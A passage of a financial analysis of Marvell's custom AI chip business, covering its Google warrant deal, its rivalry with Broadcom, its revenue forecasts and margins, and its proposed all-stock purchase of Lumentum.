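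The agreement barely changed Marvell's near-term forecasts. On the August 27 earnings call, analysts asked why Google wasn't adding more revenue in fiscal 2028. Murphy replied that Marvell's targets for custom chips already included some of this revenue and that the effect would be much larger in fiscal 2029, according to SiliconANGLE's *Marvell's stock sinks despite earnings beat and strong guidance* (2026). INDmoney's *Marvell Q2 earnings analysis* reports that the earlier target already included the revenue from the covered programs through fiscal 2028. If so, Marvell was probably working on some of these chips well before it signed the agreement in July.

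The terms also hint that Marvell will buy the wafers and sell finished chips, because design fees alone would rarely add up to $500 million, the size of each step in the schedule, let alone 240 times that. This would make Marvell a full-service partner, with a bigger part than the design role that press reports described in April. As the parts vest, Marvell's quarterly filings should give investors an unusual public record of what one hyperscaler is buying.

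### Is Marvell paying Google to buy?

Warrants of this kind have become controversial in the AI industry. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million shares, which vest as OpenAI deploys six gigawatts of AMD's processors. Critics say the supplier is paying its customer to buy. They argue that the orders make demand look stronger than it is and push up the supplier's share price, while dilution leaves existing shareholders with a smaller fraction of the company.

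Google has to buy chips to earn nearly all of its shares. Only 2.3 percent of the total vest with time, and at a share price of $300 these would be worth about $127 million even if Google ordered nothing. For the rest, Google has to buy half a billion dollars of chips to earn a benefit worth a few percent of that, so it would make little sense to buy chips it didn't need just to get the shares.

Google's terms are much less generous than OpenAI's. OpenAI can buy AMD shares for one cent each, so it receives almost the full value of each share it earns, while Google gains only if Marvell's shares rise above $206.58. Google also has plenty of cash, whereas OpenAI depended on outside funding, which made it easier to suspect that OpenAI would end up using AMD's shares to pay for AMD's chips.

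The criticism has more force when Google is choosing between suppliers. A rebate of 4 or 5 percent won't create demand for AI chips, but it could persuade Google to choose Marvell when the suppliers' offers are close, as an ordinary volume discount might. Marvell's shareholders can't know in advance what the rebate will cost them. Murphy told analysts that the structure "reflects the scale and long-term potential of the relationship." It may equally reflect Google's bargaining power, since Marvell badly wanted the customer and Google already had a supplier.

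### Marvell and Broadcom compared

Broadcom's AI business is far larger than Marvell's. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI revenue for its fiscal 2025, which ended in early November 2025, and a little over $8 billion for the next quarter. Marvell's custom chips brought in about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2026. But Broadcom's figures include network switches and other chips for AI data centers, so it is fairer to compare them with Marvell's data center revenue, though that includes some products unrelated to AI. Marvell's data center revenue was $2.65 billion in the quarter reported in December, up 75 percent from a year earlier, as Moadel notes. Broadcom's quarterly AI revenue was already about three times that amount nine months earlier.

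Market shares are hard to determine. The 20 percent share of the custom market that commentators often cite for Marvell in 2028 is the company's own target. It is based on Marvell's estimate of a $55.4 billion market, which the company presented in June 2025 and Futurum repeats. The estimate consists of $40.8 billion for main processors and $14.6 billion for attach chips. In early 2026, Broadcom's AI sales were already running at an annual rate of more than half that total, though they included switches, which Marvell's estimate leaves out. The market will probably be larger than Marvell assumed, in which case the company could reach its revenue target and still fall short of 20 percent.

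The two companies also differ in their customers and the kinds of chip they work on. Broadcom's customers include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which buys systems built around Google's TPUs. Broadcom's largest programs are for main processors. Marvell had 18 custom projects, including 12 at the four biggest American hyperscalers, but only three of those 12 were for main processors. Marvell therefore spreads its risk over more chips, but most of them are worth much less than a TPU.

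Broadcom's overall gross margin is much higher than its margin on work comparable to Marvell's. Marvell (2026) reported an adjusted gross margin of 58.9 percent for the quarter ended August 1. Broadcom's was in the high seventies in fiscal 2025, but that figure includes a large software business that costs little to run. Its chip division's margin was around two-thirds, less than ten points above Marvell's. That gap fits SemiAnalysis's view that Broadcom gets better terms on custom work than Amazon's suppliers do. Custom chips lower margins at both companies, but Futurum's *Marvell Q2 FY 2027* (2026) reports that Marvell expects its margin to stay at about the level of late fiscal 2027 while custom sales more than double.

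Marvell comes closest to Broadcom in the circuits that go into these chips. Both companies have SerDes for the fastest current links and make signal processors for optical connections, where Marvell has been strong since it bought Inphi. Futurum says Marvell's die-to-die link has more than three times the bandwidth density of UCIe, an open standard for joining dies. Hyperscalers test such circuits privately, so outsiders have little basis for ranking the two suppliers.

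Broadcom is clearly ahead in network switches. Its Tomahawk chips are the usual choice for large cloud networks. Tomahawk 6, which began shipping in mid-2025, handles 102.4 terabits per second, twice as much as Marvell's fastest switch at the time. Marvell has since introduced the Teralynx T100, but a hyperscaler that has built its network and software around Broadcom's chips needs a strong reason to change. Broadcom can also offer a customer the processor and the network together.

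### Why Google uses both

In April 2026, four months before Marvell's announcement, Broadcom disclosed an agreement to develop and supply future generations of Google's TPU. It also agreed to supply networking and other parts for Google's AI racks. The arrangement runs through 2031, so Marvell is joining a program whose most valuable work is already largely committed to Broadcom. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, works on lower-cost versions of the TPU.

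Burke describes Marvell as a second source that gives Google pricing power over Broadcom. Strictly speaking, a second source makes the same part as the first, and nothing in Marvell's filing suggests that it will make Broadcom's TPUs. But once Marvell has delivered an inference accelerator that works with Google's software, Google can press Broadcom on price by credibly threatening to give Marvell the work on a later TPU. Microsoft's reported talks with Broadcom would put similar pressure on Marvell.

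Working with Marvell also gives Google access to more engineers. A design partner can handle only a limited number of large chips at once, and Broadcom's teams are committed to the main TPU line. An experimental accelerator or a memory controller might wait a long time at Broadcom, whereas it could be one of Marvell's most important projects. Using Marvell does much less to diversify manufacturing. Both suppliers rely on TSMC for their most advanced chips, and adding a second design firm doesn't increase TSMC's wafer output, although Marvell may bring some capacity it has reserved.

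Broadcom's immediate loss is small. It keeps the TPU for the rest of the decade and misses some sales of surrounding chips, a few of which it might have wanted. The inference accelerator is the larger concern, because it replaces Broadcom-built TPUs for every model Google runs on it. Broadcom may also find it harder to raise prices when it negotiates later TPU generations with Google.

Marvell gains a third large customer and a chance to show that it can build a main processor for the industry's most experienced buyer of custom chips. But Google can move any of the five programs to Broadcom, MediaTek or its own engineers when a new generation begins, much as Amazon moved Trainium3 to Alchip. The warrant makes that slightly less likely, since Google would stop earning shares on the work it moved, but those shares are a weak deterrent with Marvell's stock at $143.90.

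## Revenue, forecasts and the dispute among investors

Marvell doesn't publish its custom chip revenue. It divides its sales into "data center" and "communications and other," and the data center group mixes custom chips with optical parts, network switches and storage products. Investors have to infer custom chip revenue from executives' remarks and outside estimates.

Marvell's data center revenue includes much more than custom AI chips. In the quarter ended May 3, 2025, it was $1.44 billion. The Next Platform estimated that $912 million of this came from AI products, with $621 million from optical links and $291 million from custom AI processors. By that estimate, custom AI processors made up about a fifth of data center revenue. The estimate is rough, because Marvell gave few specifics and the publication extrapolated from the previous quarter.

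Marvell's executives talk more freely about growth rates than about dollar amounts. Custom revenue doubled in fiscal 2026, according to Intrinsic Alpha's transcript of the March 2026 earnings call. If the usual estimate of $1.5 billion for that year is right, fiscal 2025 revenue was about $750 million. Marvell forecast growth of 20 percent for fiscal 2027, which would bring custom revenue to $1.8 billion. An analyst on the December 2025 call asked whether this was too cautious, according to StatementDog's transcript, *邁威爾科技 (MRVL) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Managers called it a solid base that relied mainly on existing large customers and new generations of their chips. They also expected custom revenue to double in fiscal 2028, to about $3.6 billion on these figures.

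Harlan Sur of JPMorgan put custom revenue much higher on the August 2026 call, at $5 billion to $6 billion in calendar 2027, which is nearly the same period as fiscal 2028 (Benzinga, *Transcript*, 2026). To reach that by doubling, custom revenue would first have to grow at least 67 percent in fiscal 2027, to between $2.5 billion and $3 billion. That is possible, since the data center business as a whole has grown far faster than Marvell expected. Murphy neither accepted nor rejected Sur's figure, saying only that custom revenue would more than double and that he hadn't "capped it."

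### Forecasts and results since 2023

Murphy set Marvell's first AI revenue target in May 2023, when he told investors that sales of AI products would at least double from about $200 million. The company set larger targets at an AI event in April 2024. At a second event, in June 2025, it estimated that the market for data center chips would reach $94 billion in 2028, which it described as 26 percent more than its estimate a year earlier. In its slides for the event, Marvell (2025) valued the custom part of that market at $6.6 billion in 2023 and forecast that it would be about eight times as large in 2028.

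| Date | Forecast or target | Outcome by December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI revenue of at least $400 million in fiscal 2024 | More than $550 million | Yes |
| April 2024 | AI revenue above $1.5 billion in fiscal 2025 | Marvell said it had passed this | Yes |
| April 2024 | AI revenue above $2.5 billion in fiscal 2026 | About $0.9 billion in the first quarter alone, on The Next Platform's estimate | Almost certainly |
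| April 2024 | Custom revenue of $8 billion to $10 billion in 2028, as Murphy later recalled it | | Not due |
| June 2025 | 20 percent of the custom market in 2028, or about $11 billion | | Not due |
| December 2025 | Company revenue of about $8.18 billion in fiscal 2026 (nine months of results plus guidance) | $8.195 billion | Yes |
| December 2025 | Company revenue of about $10 billion in fiscal 2027 | About $12.2 billion, counting guidance for the last quarter | On course to beat it |
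| December 2025 | Custom revenue growth of 20 percent in fiscal 2027 | No published figure | Unknown |
| During 2026 | Company revenue in fiscal 2028 of $16.5 billion (May), $18 billion (August), $20 billion (October) and more than $22 billion (December) | | Not due |
| October 2026 | Company revenue of $70 billion to $90 billion in fiscal 2031 | | Not due |

Marvell has met or beaten every target in the table that outsiders can check. But those targets covered all AI products or the whole company, and optical parts make up much of both. The two big targets for custom chips are for fiscal 2029, which begins around February 2028.

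The forecast for the whole company also rose much faster than the one for custom chips. Futurum reported that in December 2025 Marvell expected data center revenue to grow about 25 percent in fiscal 2027 and 40 percent in fiscal 2028, which would take it from $6 billion to $10.5 billion. By August 2026 the company expected growth of roughly 60 percent in both years, which would take it to more than $15 billion. Its forecast for custom chips in fiscal 2028 had changed only from doubling to more than doubling. Murphy told analysts in August that custom chips accounted for some of the latest $1.5 billion increase, but that the largest part probably came from switches and from optical links between the processors of a single AI system.

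The goal for fiscal 2029 has barely changed either. In August, Murphy described it as "a $10 billion kind of plus number" and pointed out that it wasn't new. He also said the Google agreement could raise it.

### The latest quarter and gross margins

Marvell's revenue in the quarter ended October 31, 2026 was $3.155 billion, up 52 percent from a year earlier. *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, notes that this was $5.2 million above the midpoint of Marvell's guidance but very slightly below what analysts expected. Data center revenue was $2.65 billion, or 84 percent of the total, up from 73 percent a year earlier. For the next quarter, Marvell forecast revenue of $3.9 billion, plus or minus 5 percent, with data center sales more than doubling from a year earlier.

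Adjusted gross margin fell to 58.4 percent from 59.7 percent. Marvell (2024) reported 60.5 percent for the same quarter two years earlier. The adjusted figure excludes share-based pay and the cost of writing down technology that Marvell acquired with other companies. Custom chips reduce the overall margin because their own margins are lower.

Over those two years, adjusted gross profit doubled from about $920 million to $1.84 billion, while gross margin fell by about two percentage points. Marvell's operating costs grew more slowly than its sales, so its adjusted operating margin rose over the past year from 36.3 to 37.5 percent. Shareholders have reason to worry about low-margin revenue if it requires much more engineering or working capital, but so far the company's profits have grown along with it.

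In August, Marvell's finance chief expected the gross margin to stay between 57.5 and 58.5 percent through the end of the fiscal year because custom sales were accelerating. In December the company forecast 59 to 60 percent for the next quarter, which is a bit surprising. Perhaps custom chips are more profitable than the company expected, or optical parts and switches are growing so fast that custom chips make up a smaller share of sales. Only the first would be good news for the custom business, but investors can't tell which is true without a separate figure for custom chips.

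### The growth Marvell's targets require

Marvell's revenue for the first nine months of fiscal 2027 was $8.312 billion. Adding the $3.9 billion forecast for the last quarter gives $12.2 billion for the year, about 49 percent more than in fiscal 2026. Revenue would have to grow by about 80 percent to reach $22 billion in fiscal 2028.

Marvell's revenue would then have to grow about 54 percent a year for three years to get from $22 billion to $80 billion, the middle of its fiscal 2031 range.

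| Fiscal 2031 revenue | Yearly growth needed after fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|
| $46.85 billion (analysts' average before the October event) | 29% |
| $70 billion (bottom of Marvell's range) | 47% |
| $80 billion (middle) | 54% |
| $90 billion (top) | 60% |

The analysts' average comes from KSL's *Marvell raises 2028 revenue forecast on strong AI data center demand* (2026), a Reuters report, and covers only four analysts. Even the bottom of Marvell's range is about 50 percent above that average. Marvell's revenue grew 42 percent in fiscal 2026, its best recent year before this one. To reach the middle of the range, the company would have to grow faster than that for four more years, from a much larger base. In the last of those years, it would have to add about $28 billion of revenue, more than it expects for all of fiscal 2028.

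If the custom business takes in $3.6 billion in fiscal 2028, its revenue must nearly triple in a single year to reach $10 billion. On Sur's estimate, it would have to roughly double. Google could make a large difference. It would have to spend $18.5 billion a year to earn all of its warrant shares, which is nearly a quarter of the $80 billion, but it doesn't have to buy anything.

### What optimists and sceptics argue about

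Sceptics worry most about how few customers Marvell has. In its results for fiscal 2026, Marvell (2026) warns that it depends on a few customers for much of its revenue and that its major customers make up a growing share. Its balance sheet may also reflect this reliance on large customers. The money customers owed Marvell more than doubled during the year, to $2.19 billion, while revenue grew 42 percent. Based on fourth-quarter sales in each year, customers owed about 90 days of revenue, up from 52. Large shipments late in the quarter or longer payment terms for big buyers could explain the increase.

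This dependence makes the loss of a main processor especially serious. In May 2025 Murphy called the lead XPU program "a key revenue driver for our custom business," and most of the evidence suggests that Alchip has since taken the leading role on that customer's next chip, Trainium3. Marvell forecasts that growth will slow from 100 percent to 20 percent in fiscal 2027, which would fit either the loss of most of Trainium3 or a gap between two generations of a chip.

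Optimists reply that Marvell has other large programs coming. Vivek Arya of Bank of America said in August that investors were assuming only $600 million to $700 million in fiscal 2028 from the second big XPU customer, probably Microsoft. If custom revenue must grow by $1.8 billion that year to double, this program would supply at least a third of the increase. Murphy said Marvell had estimated the program's revenue conservatively and that the outlook had improved each quarter. But if the customer is Microsoft, Microsoft's reported talks with Broadcom put Marvell's role in later generations of the chip in doubt.

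Attach chips are the other main counterargument to concerns about lost processors. In June 2025, 13 of Marvell's 18 sockets were for attach chips, with nine at the four largest American hyperscalers and four at smaller or newer cloud companies. Those smaller or newer companies also accounted for two XPU sockets, and Converge Digest reported that Murphy saw these newer buyers as a big change in the market. Since then, a memory shortage has led customers to use more of Marvell's CXL memory-expansion chips, a type of attach chip, and Murphy told analysts that the company had won additional designs.

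According to Marvell's slides, an XPU brings in several billion dollars over 18 to 24 months, while an attach chip brings in several hundred million over two to four years. If an XPU brings in $3 billion over two years and an attach chip $500 million over three, the XPU earns $1.5 billion a year and the attach chip about $167 million. Marvell would then need nine attach chips to replace the annual revenue from one lost XPU, which is as many attach sockets as it had at the four largest hyperscalers combined. The attach business makes Marvell's revenue steadier, but it would take years to make up for losing a program the size of Trainium.

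The same slides list more than 50 possible projects at more than ten customers in Marvell's $75 billion pipeline, and Marvell won't win all of them. A third are for XPUs. If the other 33 or so are attach chips worth $500 million each, they account for less than $17 billion, and about 17 XPUs have to bring in the remaining $58 billion or so. Most of the pipeline's value therefore depends on the XPU contracts, which are the hardest to win and keep.

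Bookings are better evidence of demand, because they are orders that customers have already placed. Marvell said in March that bookings were growing at a record pace, and in August it called AI-related bookings "exceptionally robust." But the March release doesn't give an amount, and customers can sometimes cancel orders at little cost. Marvell is also prepaying suppliers roughly $1 billion this year, which is harder to dismiss because the company is spending its own money. Some of the capacity it is paying for, though, may be for optical parts or switches rather than custom chips.

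The Google agreement probably did the most to strengthen the optimists' case in 2026. It shows that Google trusts Marvell with several kinds of custom chip at once. But Murphy said the agreement covers programs Marvell won over the past several years as well as recent wins and possible future projects. Investors who had already counted the earlier programs would count them twice if they treated the whole agreement as new business.

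Murphy's answers on the August call gave sceptics another complaint. Tom O'Malley of Barclays asked how Google's purchases would divide between the inference accelerator and attach chips. Sur asked for a new custom target for fiscal 2029, and Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked how large an increase to expect in that year and the next. Murphy gave none of them a number, saying he wanted "to save a little bit of firepower" for the October investor day. Hyperscalers expect suppliers to keep their plans secret, which is a fair reason to say little about one customer but a weaker reason to withhold total custom revenue, which would cover many customers. Murphy also has a personal stake in how investors see the company, since he receives much of his pay in Marvell shares.

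### The share price and the Lumentum purchase

Marvell's shares have moved sharply on news about custom chips. In late August 2025 they fell more than 18 percent in a day after the company forecast flat data center revenue for the following quarter. Murphy attributed this to uneven orders for custom chips and promised a much stronger quarter after that. In December 2025 the shares fell about 7 percent on the day Benchmark withdrew its recommendation over Trainium. The custom chip business was bringing in around $400 million a quarter during this period.

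Investors became more optimistic about Marvell in 2026. By October 6, when the company raised its fiscal 2028 forecast to $20 billion, its shares had more than tripled since the start of the year, and they rose about another 7 percent that morning. But investors also came to expect more. SiliconANGLE reported that the shares fell after the August results, even though Marvell had beaten its guidance and raised its forecasts.

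At the start of November, Marvell announced that it would buy Lumentum, which makes lasers and other optical parts for data centers. Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn* put the deal's value at $115 billion. Marvell is paying entirely in shares, 4.5 of its own for each Lumentum share. This would increase Marvell's share count by roughly half and give Lumentum's owners about 33 percent of the combined company.

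The terms of Marvell's Lumentum deal valued each Lumentum share at $1,132 on October 28, the last trading day before rumors of the deal, and at about $657 by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Marvell Market Value Falls $140 Billion, Cutting Lumentum Deal’s Implied Value* (2026). At 4.5 Marvell shares per Lumentum share, Marvell's share price fell 42 percent, from about $252 to $146. With around 900 million shares, Marvell lost about $95 billion in market value. The $140 billion in the headline must be measured from an earlier, higher share price.

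Much of the fall seems to have come before the official announcement. *AI需求强劲驱动 Marvell Q3增长加速 定制芯片前景可期* (2026), from another Chinese financial site, 中财网, reported on December 1 that the shares had lost 27 percent in a month and were about 56 percent below their high for the year. By those figures, the price was near $200 at the end of October, so the shares had probably dropped by about a fifth within days of the first rumors. *Marvell Slides 3%, Lumentum Drops 6% on $115 Billion All-Stock Merger Deal* (Moadel, 2026) reported that they fell another 3 percent on November 2. 中财网 attributed the fall to worries about dilution and a general decline in AI shares.

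The fall in Marvell's shares seems to have little to do with investors' view of custom chips. The company raised its fiscal 2028 forecast again on December 1, and the shares fell anyway. Buying Lumentum would leave Marvell's shareholders with only two-thirds of the custom business, but they would gain a large stake in optics. Murphy argues for combining the two kinds of product on the grounds that hyperscalers want one supplier for the whole connection between processors, including the switch and the optics. If he is right, owning Lumentum's lasers could also help Marvell win custom work.

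The deal also adds risks unrelated to chip design. Regulators in the United States, China and elsewhere have to approve it, as do both companies' shareholders. If the deal falls through in certain ways, Marvell could owe up to $5.8 billion, more than the $3.9 billion of cash it held at the end of October. The companies first expected to close the deal in the first half of 2028, but Murphy has since become more hopeful about closing at the end of 2027.

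Marvell expects adjusted earnings of more than $30 a share in fiscal 2031 on its own and more than $35 with Lumentum. On the morning after the December results, its shares traded at $143.90, less than five times the lower figure. Investors would normally pay a much higher multiple for a company growing by half each year, so most of them evidently don't expect Marvell to meet the target. Some analysts are more hopeful. EconoTimes reported that Wells Fargo set a price target of $220 the same day.
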